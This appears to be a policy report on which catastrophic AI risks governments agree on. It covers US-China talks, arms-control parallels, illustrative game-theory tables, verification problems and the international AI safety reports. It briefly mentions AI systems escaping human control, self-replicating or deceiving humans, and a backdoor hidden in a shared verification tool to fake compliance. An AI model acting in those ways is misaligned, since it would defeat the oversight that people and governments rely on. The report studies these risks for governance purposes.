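# Which Catastrophic AI Risks States Agree On and Which They Dispute

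## Which risks are meant and what counts as agreement between states

Governments have discussed the dangers of artificial intelligence with each other for more than a decade, first about weapons that choose their own targets and since 2023 about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. Rival states have adopted common language or made each other promises on some dangers, but they cannot agree on what other dangers are.

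The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are the clearest case. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, while disputing most other questions about the technology, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Earlier that year, a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, the most capable models, from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, they had still not resolved their dispute over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). At the same meeting, Trump opposed regulating AI, saying rules might slow innovation, and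 Xi urged that humans keep control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Other governments have their own priorities and do not simply side with the United States or China, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes. It describes Europe as writing some of the most demanding AI rules in the world, while India and many developing countries care most about who gets access to frontier models and on what conditions. Whether the piece's title is accurate depends on which risks one counts and what one calls agreement.

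### The seven categories of risk

Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its most extreme form is autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running without human help. Help with biological and chemical weapons means that a model gives someone uplift, a greater ability to cause harm than they would have without it. AI-enabled cyberattack covers break-ins to computer systems by people using models and by AI agents, which are systems that use tools to plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision. Military AI means autonomous weapons and software that proposes targets or advises commanders, including on decisions about nuclear weapons.

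Mass surveillance is the use of AI to watch, identify and sort whole populations, which once required an enormous staff. Disinformation is false or manipulative content, which AI makes easy to produce and target. Governments disagree about whether the harm is the falsehood itself or the threat to their political order. Power concentration occurs when AI gives a small group, a company or a government control that others can no longer check or remove.

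These risks can overlap. An AI agent that escapes its operators' control and breaks into a hospital's network is both a loss of control and a cyberattack. Such overlaps make it harder to decide whether to call the other state. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

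The seven categories also include harms that are not catastrophic, such as a cyberattack that steals one company's customer records. A catastrophic risk is a possible harm of very large scale that is hard or impossible to reverse. In the narrow sense, the term covers mass death and loss of human control, while the broad sense adds lasting political harms, such as the end of self-government. An engineered pandemic would be a catastrophe in both senses. If a government used AI to make every future election meaningless but killed nobody, that would be a catastrophe only in the broad sense.

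Loss of control, weapons assistance, cyberattack and military AI can all meet the narrow definition. Surveillance, disinformation and power concentration mostly qualify only under the broad one, although a forged video that started a war between nuclear powers would meet the narrow definition on deaths alone. Choosing between the definitions is political, because applying the broad one requires a judgment about which political order deserves protection. If an AI-assisted autocracy replaced an elected government, for example, people would lose self-government, but an existing autocracy may describe the same outcome as stability.

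Whether states appear to agree depends on which risks are counted. The GCSP article lists four that "nobody disputes": cyber escalation, biological and chemical uplift, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control. It leaves out surveillance and power concentration, and covers military AI only through cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. It includes persuasion, although governments differ widely on which persuasion is dangerous. Its evidence is mostly laws, guidance and risk frameworks that governments and companies in China, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, South Korea, the EU and India drew up separately. These are good evidence of similar concerns, but they do not show that states have agreed on anything with one another.

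### Recognition, commitment, verification

Agreement between states comes at three levels. States recognize a risk when they name it in a joint text, make a commitment when they promise to act on it, and agree to verification when they accept a way of checking that others act.

Arms control has well-known examples of recognition, commitment and verification. In November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly stated in Geneva that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. This was recognition, since both leaders acknowledged the danger but the statement took no missiles out of service. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 added commitment. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, a member from the start, ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. The Chemical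 Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also includes verification. Members declare their stocks and relevant plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check them on site.

The levels are easy to apply to treaties but harder to apply to what governments have produced on AI, much of which consists of press statements. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing published separate accounts instead of a joint document. The accounts match on the essentials, which are a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. Where both governments have put the same promise in writing, it is reasonable to treat the overlap as a joint text. The promise is a commitment, but a modest one, because neither side agreed to build anything differently. It is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that lowers the chance of misunderstanding between rivals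 without limiting their capabilities.

An oral agreement that only one side describes is weaker evidence. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent applied the principle to "any military decisions" in one passage and only to "major military actions" in the next. The first promise is much broader, since armies make thousands of small decisions a day, and without an agreed wording nobody can tell which one the two presidents meant. Bessent's account is promising, but it does not amount to recognition until both governments publish the same words.

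Statements by scientists do not count as agreement between states either. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries and grouped under "joint statements" some that governments had signed and others that came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments including those of the United States and China acknowledged "unintended issues of control". The researchers, meeting in the same period, went much further. They wrote of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" and wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Wasil and Durgin identify the signatories, but a quick reader would still think that Washington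 and Beijing had agreed to much more than they had.

Unofficial talks of this sort, which diplomats call Track II, are still useful because officials can later adopt what experts have worked out. The experts' conclusions become agreement between states only when officials adopt them. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of these talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

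### The venues and the texts

Most joint language on AI comes from the AI summits, the United Nations' scientific panel and Global Dialogue, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and the US-China channel. The summits are a series of international meetings, attended by governments and companies, that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The UN panel consists of independent experts who assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue lets all member states discuss how to govern it. The Geneva talks take place under a UN convention on conventional arms and cover weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The US-China channel is the arrangement between the two countries of September 2026.

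Three other texts each come from a single government or bloc, so each is evidence of what one party fears or wants. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a guide to AI risks and countermeasures. The government drafted version 2.0 with research organisations and leading companies and released it on 15 September 2025, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) regards it as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary measures developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the Trump administration's programme for keeping the United States ahead in AI.

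### Why silence does not prove disagreement

An issue's absence from a joint text does not by itself show that states dispute it. Disagreement is sometimes the reason, but negotiators may also have settled the issue earlier or handed it to another set of officials. One side may be willing to discuss it in private but not to see it in print, or nobody may have raised it.

Summit statements are also short. The Chinese statement of September 2026 covered eight outcomes in one page. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists them, including tariffs, drug enforcement, Iran and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta, and gives AI two sentences. Such a document is a poor guide to everything the leaders discussed. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet, although the subject had reportedly featured prominently in the private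 talks, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit highlights trade deals* noted. The omission is not evidence that the two governments agree about Taiwan, and we know from other sources that they disagree.

Military AI is the more instructive case because an agreement already existed. In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed on the principle that nuclear weapons must always stay under human control. Xinhua's report on the September 2026 outcomes contains nothing about this principle or about AI in weapons generally, although it does mention a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. The omission does not show that the two countries disagreed over AI and nuclear weapons. In their June 2026 collection, Xiao and colleagues still treated the 2024 principle as the foundation for further talks, and in November Bessent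 made his remarks about human involvement. The leaders may have reached some new understanding between September and November, but that would not mean they had been opposed before.

A vote against a resolution, a refusal to sign, a formal reservation or a rival text on the same subject is better evidence of disagreement than a risk's omission from a document. Without any of these, the omission shows only that the states did not recognize the risk in that document.

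### One Chinese word for safety and security

States that have signed the same words do not necessarily mean the same thing by them. The September statements differ even over the name of the technology. According to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's English report uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. That difference is probably harmless. The word *anquan* (安全) is a more serious source of difference.

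English-speaking engineers usually distinguish safety, which is mainly about accidents and malfunctions, from security, which is mainly about protection from hostile people. Chinese computer scientists have long translated both as *anquan*, according to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for clearer technical vocabulary. The paper argues that the two ideas differ in where the harm comes from, what evidence engineers need and which organisations are responsible. It opens with the example of the AI Safety Institute, which the UK government founded in 2023 and later renamed the AI Security Institute. Many people in the field took the new name as a change of priorities, but the change is invisible in a Chinese translation that uses *anquan* for both words.

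The word *anquan* is common in Chinese policy. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of how the United States, the EU and China treat AI as a security matter, counted it 196 times in its Chinese texts, against 371 for "artificial intelligence" and 44 for "governance". The paper translates *anquan* as "safety". Official translators also have to choose between "safety" and "security". TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, uses both in the English version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, the framework's first edition. There, *anquan* is translated as "safety" in "AI safety risks" but as "security" in the first principle, which calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security".

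The ambiguity matters beyond translation because the Chinese term also covers the security of the political system. Wasil and Durgin quote from a TC260 standard for generative AI services, the chatbots and image generators that the public uses. One clause tells providers to treat with caution any model with the "ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify", a concern shared by Americans who worry about loss of control. Another lists content that incites the subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system among the main security risks. The standard also requires providers to suspend users who keep trying to generate "illegal, unhealthy information". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concluded from a later set of standards that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".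 That verdict may be too sweeping, since the standard that Wasil and Durgin quote also covers self-replication, but the difference in meaning could still affect an agreement. If American and Chinese officials sign a promise to cooperate on "AI safety", the Americans may believe they have agreed to prevent accidents, while the Chinese text gives Beijing room to include censorship.

Specialists on both sides know that "AI safety" means different things in Chinese and English, and the experts in the Tsinghua-Brookings dialogue have produced three reports on AI terminology alone. The simplest remedy for negotiators is to name a specific hazard instead of a value such as safety. For example, a sentence about keeping nuclear weapons under human control means much the same in both languages.

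## Why rival states can agree on some risks and not on others

Naming a specific hazard helps officials understand each other, but they may still want different things. In 2024 the United States and China already both wanted humans to control nuclear weapons. They only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Few other AI risks are that simple. Agreement depends on who causes the harm and who suffers it, whether governments want the capability behind it, whether a safeguard would burden one side more than the other, and whether each side can verify the other's compliance without exposing its own secrets.

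### Who causes the harm and who wants the capability

Governments agree most easily on harm caused by terrorists or criminals. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects little good faith from Beijing but accepts that both countries want to stop such groups from using AI to build a biological weapon. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a Chinese analyst at Tsinghua University, also considers misuse by non-state actors the best place to start.

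Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a small poll that points the same way. Thirteen experts rated 12 possible topics for US-China talks by feasibility and value. The topics with the highest combined ratings were AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Seven of the experts were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and they were much more pessimistic than the other six, who came from unofficial dialogues. The former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue. Kimmel found the experts through personal contacts and referrals, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

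Rivals can also cooperate to prevent accidents whose damage would cross borders. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

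Agreement is harder when the danger comes from something governments want for themselves. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both Washington and Beijing would give up the advantages of AI. Agreement is also harder when a rule would burden one country more than another. MacCarthy and Schonander say that almost all of China's models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. A rule against releasing such models would therefore fall mainly on Chinese companies, and Beijing would probably see it as an attempt to hold China back.

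### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for this report and do not estimate any real risk. They show what a state gains or loses, on average, depending on whether it and its rival hold back. Holding back means installing a safeguard in the accident case and giving up a capability in the others.

| Case | Neither holds back | Only this state does | Only the other does | Both hold back |
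|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared accident | −10 | −13 | −5 | −8 |
| Rival weapon, equal states | −2 | −12 | 10 | 0 |
| Rival weapon, leading state | 8 | −12 | 20 | 0 |
| Domestic control | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

In the accident case, each state without a safeguard adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which each state loses 100. The safeguard costs 8. A state that installs it spends 8 to reduce its own expected loss by 5, so neither installs it and each has an expected loss of 10. If both installed it, each would lose only 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better without the safeguard whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both installed it. Misuse by terrorists can work the same way, since a disease engineered with one country's AI can spread to the other.

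An agreement changes the two states' behaviour only if the safeguard costs between 5 and 10. If it cost less than 5, each state would install it for its own benefit without an agreement. If it cost more than 10, neither would want it even if the other installed one too.

In the second case, a weapon benefits its holder by 10 and harms the rival by 12. If both states have it, each ends up with −2, so two equal states gain from a mutual limit. But suppose one state is ahead and its weapon benefits it by 20. If both are armed, the leader ends up with 8. A mutual limit would reduce that to 0, so the leader refuses. The follower would gain only 2 from the limit, which is too little to compensate the leader for losing 8.

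*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the rival's capability. A state that pauses to improve safety becomes less secure if its rival keeps racing. If safety work also slows progress, both states choose less safety than would be best for the world. Equal states gain from a mutual limit only if the coefficient is above 1, meaning that each loses more from the rival's capability than it gains from its own. In the weapon example, the coefficient is 1.2 (12 divided by 10).

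In the third case, a surveillance tool gives each government a benefit of 10, whatever the other does, and harms only that government's own citizens. Under a mutual ban, both governments would lose 10 and gain nothing, so neither has anything to offer the other. The citizens may lose far more than 10 from the tool, but their loss does not count in this calculation unless they can penalize their government for it.

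Domestic harms are easier to discuss when no government wants them. Xiao suggests that protecting children and helping workers through changes in employment may be the least politically sensitive topics for the two countries. But each government could do much of that work alone.

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out domestic politics. Semafor reported after the May 2026 summit that American opinion on talking to China about AI does not divide neatly by party. Officials may also lack the capacity to carry out what their leaders want. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes many agencies with overlapping mandates and suggests that this may be a more immediate constraint than mistrust.

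The model also leaves out values. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) lists differences over principles and over the role of the United Nations as obstacles, alongside commercial competition. Values can also help states agree. Governments have signed human rights treaties that restrict what they do at home, which the third case would not predict. Some governments care about people abroad, and a new democratic government may want to bind its successors.

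Real governments, unlike the two states in the example, have to guess the odds of an accident. A government that put the risk at 3% per unprotected state would reject even a mutual safeguard, because it would cost 8 and prevent an expected loss of only 6. At 9%, the government would install the safeguard even if the other state did not. Two governments with identical interests could therefore disagree because one estimates a higher risk.

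### Checking without exposing secrets

Both the accident deal and the weapon deal tempt each state to cheat. Suppose each state abandons a deal as soon as it discovers the other cheating. A state that secretly skips the accident safeguard then loses 5 if it is not caught and 10 if it is, while an honest state loses 8. Cheating is therefore the better choice unless the chance of discovery is above 60%. A state that cheats on the weapon deal gains 10 if it is not caught and loses 2 if it is, while an honest state gets 0, so the chance of discovery has to be above 83% to deter cheating. Weapons limits therefore need closer checking, but weapons are also what states most want to hide.

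Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is the conflict between verifying compliance and keeping the inspected state secure. Fear of cheating alone does not explain why agreements are rare, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. But inspectors may also learn other things, such as how to attack the base they are visiting. A deal is possible only if monitoring reveals enough to expose cheating but too little to endanger the inspected state.

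Coe and Vaynman's cases show how hard that balance is to strike. They write that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreements of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

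The same naval agreements can look like a warning. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* points out that Japan withdrew from the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built freely, after the other members had spent years planning their navies around the limits. It attributes both this failure and the secret Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention partly to the difficulty of verification. That explanation fits the Soviet case much better, because Japan left openly and better inspections would not have kept it in the treaty.

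States can verify limits on some technologies more easily than on others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the economy use them. Long-range missiles are easy to tell from civilian technology and have few uses, which made them relatively suitable for arms control. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but they are few enough for states to tolerate intensive inspections. Drones and cyber weapons resemble civilian technology and are widely used, so inspectors would have to look closely and would see much that is unrelated to the agreement. States failed to reach agreements on almost all technologies of this kind.

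General-purpose AI seems to have both problems. The same model can help a hospital and an army, and much of the economy uses such models. The R Street Institute argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage for inspectors to measure. Large data centres may be a partial exception, because inspectors could count the chips and audit how companies use them. But visits might also reveal the centres' security systems and hardware weaknesses.

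Even good inspections must detect cheating early enough to leave time for a response. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower. The pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The follower begins six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's advances. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that started later could catch up faster. After 24 months, it would need only 5.74 months.

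In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a pause from the start. These figures are illustrative and do not predict how long a real pause would last. The model counts only the resources spent on monitoring. It omits the loss of secrets that Coe and Vaynman emphasise, which would make a deal even harder.

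Equality gives both states in the weapon example a reason to accept a limit, but in Gan's model it also leaves them less time to react to cheating. A follower in the model that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### Which safety research rivals could share

Rivals can also cooperate on research without limiting what either side builds. Bucknall and colleagues looked at four areas of technical work: ways of verifying claims about AI systems, shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. For each, they asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage.

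Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols the less challenging areas for cooperation. Verification research mostly concerns ways to confirm a claim one side has already made, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and this need not make models more capable. It still carries risks, because a partner might hide a backdoor in a jointly developed tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident, mostly record what all parties already know, although governments may try to shape them to favour their own companies.

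Infrastructure includes software for safety research and shared computing clusters, both of which people could also use to build more capable or harmful systems. Evaluations measure what a model can do, sometimes by finding prompts that bring out its best performance on dangerous tasks. A rival could use the same techniques to make its own models stronger. Tests of hacking ability may also require sensitive knowledge of a country's defences.

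Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperating in each area but not the benefits, and they do not advise against cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations. A test for less sensitive problems, such as biased output, may be quite safe to share. Their judgement about verification also applies to developing the tools together, and does not mean that governments would let each other's inspectors use them.

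### Limits, crisis management or exchange of information

Analysts disagree about how much US-China talks should try to achieve. The most ambitious want limits on AI development. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan describes, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres throughout the pause.

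McGuire also wants limits eventually, but thinks any agreement now would be "impossible to verify". McGuire would first tighten export controls to widen the US lead from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then have more reason to accept a deal that put even modest constraints on American AI, and to fear punishment if it cheated. MacCarthy and Schonander cite McGuire as an advocate of using the dialogue to negotiate constraints, which makes the proposal sound more immediate than it is.

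This plan has two difficulties. A larger lead gives China more to gain from a deal, but it also gives the United States more to lose, like the leading state in the weapon example. China may also respond by trying to catch up. Kimmel observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from behind, and considers this the better parallel for AI. The gap may already be closing. Leading Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in October, down from 9% in May, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

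Others would focus on crises. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants a crisis mechanism with red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyber operations and military escalation. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the two countries' military maritime talks. Xiao would start with emergency contact points between agencies, because a government might mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. The R Street Institute also supports crisis channels but opposes any enforceable limits.

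The other side may not answer an emergency call. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a line meant for such emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Regular meetings might make officials more willing to answer, but they cannot guarantee it.

MacCarthy and Schonander prefer a continuing exchange of information between technical experts, with no bargaining or red lines for now. They borrow the idea of parallel action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whose *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) argues that each country should make its AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. Talks would help each side learn how to test models and see what precautions the other is taking, and any binding agreements would be a bonus.

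This approach requires the least from both governments, but it works best when a safeguard is worth its price to a country acting alone, which in the accident example means a price below 5. Information might lower the price or lead a government to raise its estimate of the danger. But if the price stayed at 8 and the risk at 5%, both states could fully understand the problem and still do nothing. Sheehan acknowledges that parallel action may not be enough.

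Exchange also carries risks. Sheehan particularly wants the two countries to share methods of testing for dangerous capabilities, which falls within an area that Bucknall and colleagues found more challenging. To limit the risk, he proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability, and discussing only general approaches when the details are too sensitive. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan suggested starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, according to China Daily. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the same audience that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it.

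## What the two international scientific reports include and leave out

Governments have set up two scientific projects that could give negotiators a common starting point when they lack data and see the risks differently. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit and covers general-purpose AI. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026 and covers more subjects, including health, education and farming. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the first project and co-chairs the second. Experts from dozens of countries worked on both reports, but neither is an agreement between those countries, because no government had to accept the contents.

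### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments that met at Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the review process. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The team of more than 30 writers then sends a combined draft to senior researchers, to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, and to reviewers from civil society and from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers consider the comments and make changes "where appropriate".

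The writers have "full discretion" over the report's content, while the advisory panel gives "technical feedback only" and endorses no policy. The report makes no policy recommendations and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it.

Governments are still closely involved in the reports. The British government holds the copyright, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat together with Mila, the research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Some of the panel's nominees are officials. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists nominees from the US Department of Commerce, the European AI Office and the office of the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, although China and India both chose academics. An official on the panel can object to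 a passage before publication, but the writers can keep it anyway.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. Work on the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then released test results for its o3 model that were much better than those of any earlier system, and Bengio had to add a note about them. In October 2025 he began to issue shorter reports between editions. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI systems. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its judgement that AI systems could not yet escape human control applies to the models of that time.

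### From 13 risks to eight

Both editions sort risks into three categories. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions occur when the system itself fails or behaves unexpectedly. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. The topics within these categories changed considerably between editions.

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
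|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias | Dropped |
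| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI research and development divide | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | Dropped |
| Systemic risks | Risks of copyright infringement | Dropped |
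| Systemic risks | Not included | Risks to human autonomy |

The second report drops six of the first report's 13 topics and adds one, on whether people who rely on AI can still make their own informed choices. It also moves the discussion of open-weight models from the chapter on risks to the chapter on risk management. Most of the new topic names make little difference. The change from "manipulation of public opinion" to "influence and manipulation" is larger, because the new section also covers how chatbots affect individual users' beliefs.

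Bengio writes in the foreword that the team narrowed the report "following extensive consultation" to what it calls emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Scientists know least about these risks, so a careful review of the evidence is most useful there. The team also wanted to avoid duplicating the work of the new UN panel, which would study broader social effects.

These are reasonable grounds, but the cuts mostly affected the risks that governments find hardest to discuss. Privacy was the topic closest to mass surveillance, and market concentration was the closest to power concentration. A footnote in the 2026 edition lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of omitted topics, but not market concentration. In a foreword to the same edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that it reviews challenges including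 "concentration of power", but none of the eight sections is about that.

Governments had already endorsed some of the concerns that the scientists later dropped, so the cuts do not show that governments disagree about the missing topics. Bengio and colleagues point out that the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed, also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

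Bengio and colleagues warn that a risk's inclusion in the report does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it requires government action. The 2026 edition includes fake sexual images and the loss of writing jobs because AI is changing them quickly and the evidence is incomplete. They seriously harm the people affected, but they are not catastrophes in the narrow sense.

Readers who know European law may also misunderstand the word "systemic". In the EU's AI Act, it refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the cause. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could pose a systemic risk under the Act, whereas Bengio and colleagues would classify the same danger as malicious use.

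### The missing American nominee

Thirty countries nominated experts for the first edition, and so did the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The 30 countries were those invited to Bletchley, according to the British government's list, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members* (2025). They included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya, but not Russia.

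The list in the 2026 edition is the same except that it omits the United States, leaving 29 countries. Bengio and colleagues write of nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate only because the figure includes the EU, the UN and the OECD.

In July 2025, six months after Trump returned to office, the British list still included an American nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Bengio later confirmed that the US government had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. Its reasons are unclear. It may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects in general, since it had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before publication.

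A country that backs the report by nominating an expert is not endorsing its findings or promising anything, so it does not reject anything by withdrawing that expert. American researchers continued to work on the report, and its writers include people from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The forewords are the closest the reports come to government endorsement. British and French ministers wrote them for the first edition, and British and Indian ministers for the second. The ministers praise the work, then discuss their own priorities. India's Vaishnaw, for example, ties AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page introducing the report, names the country's representative on the panel and describes the report as scientific information without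 policy recommendations, but does not adopt the findings as Australian policy.

### The UN panel and its seven domains

The UN panel is more independent of governments. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the panel's rules. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff may not join. Their annual report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also publish briefs on single subjects, as they did in September 2026.

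Governments could nominate candidates, but anyone could apply. The UN Secretary-General chose 40 people from more than 2,600 applications, and the General Assembly appointed them. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the panel, the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

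Four months later they published the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. It groups its findings into seven domains:

- how AI works, how it has progressed and where it may be heading
- its uses in research, medicine, schools and farming
- its effects on the economy
- its effects on security, on the systems societies depend on and on the environment
- democracy, human rights and the information people receive
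- culture, personal well-being and autonomy, and the protection of children
- how to manage and govern AI and make it reliable

These domains are fields of study rather than categories of risk. The second is mostly about benefits, such as earlier screening for disease and better forecasts for farmers. The risks are spread across the other domains and include much of what Bengio's other team had dropped a few months earlier, such as privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. The panel also discusses government surveillance and warns of "authoritarian capture", two subjects on which states rarely agree on wording.

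The report does not establish that every panel member accepted those passages. Unanimous acceptance would be remarkable, because the panel includes two Chinese members, two Americans and one Russian. But the report represents a "broad consensus", and the panel states that no member is expected to endorse every point. The report does not record who dissented from what, so a reader can conclude that the members were willing to publish it together, but not that any particular member agrees with a particular sentence.

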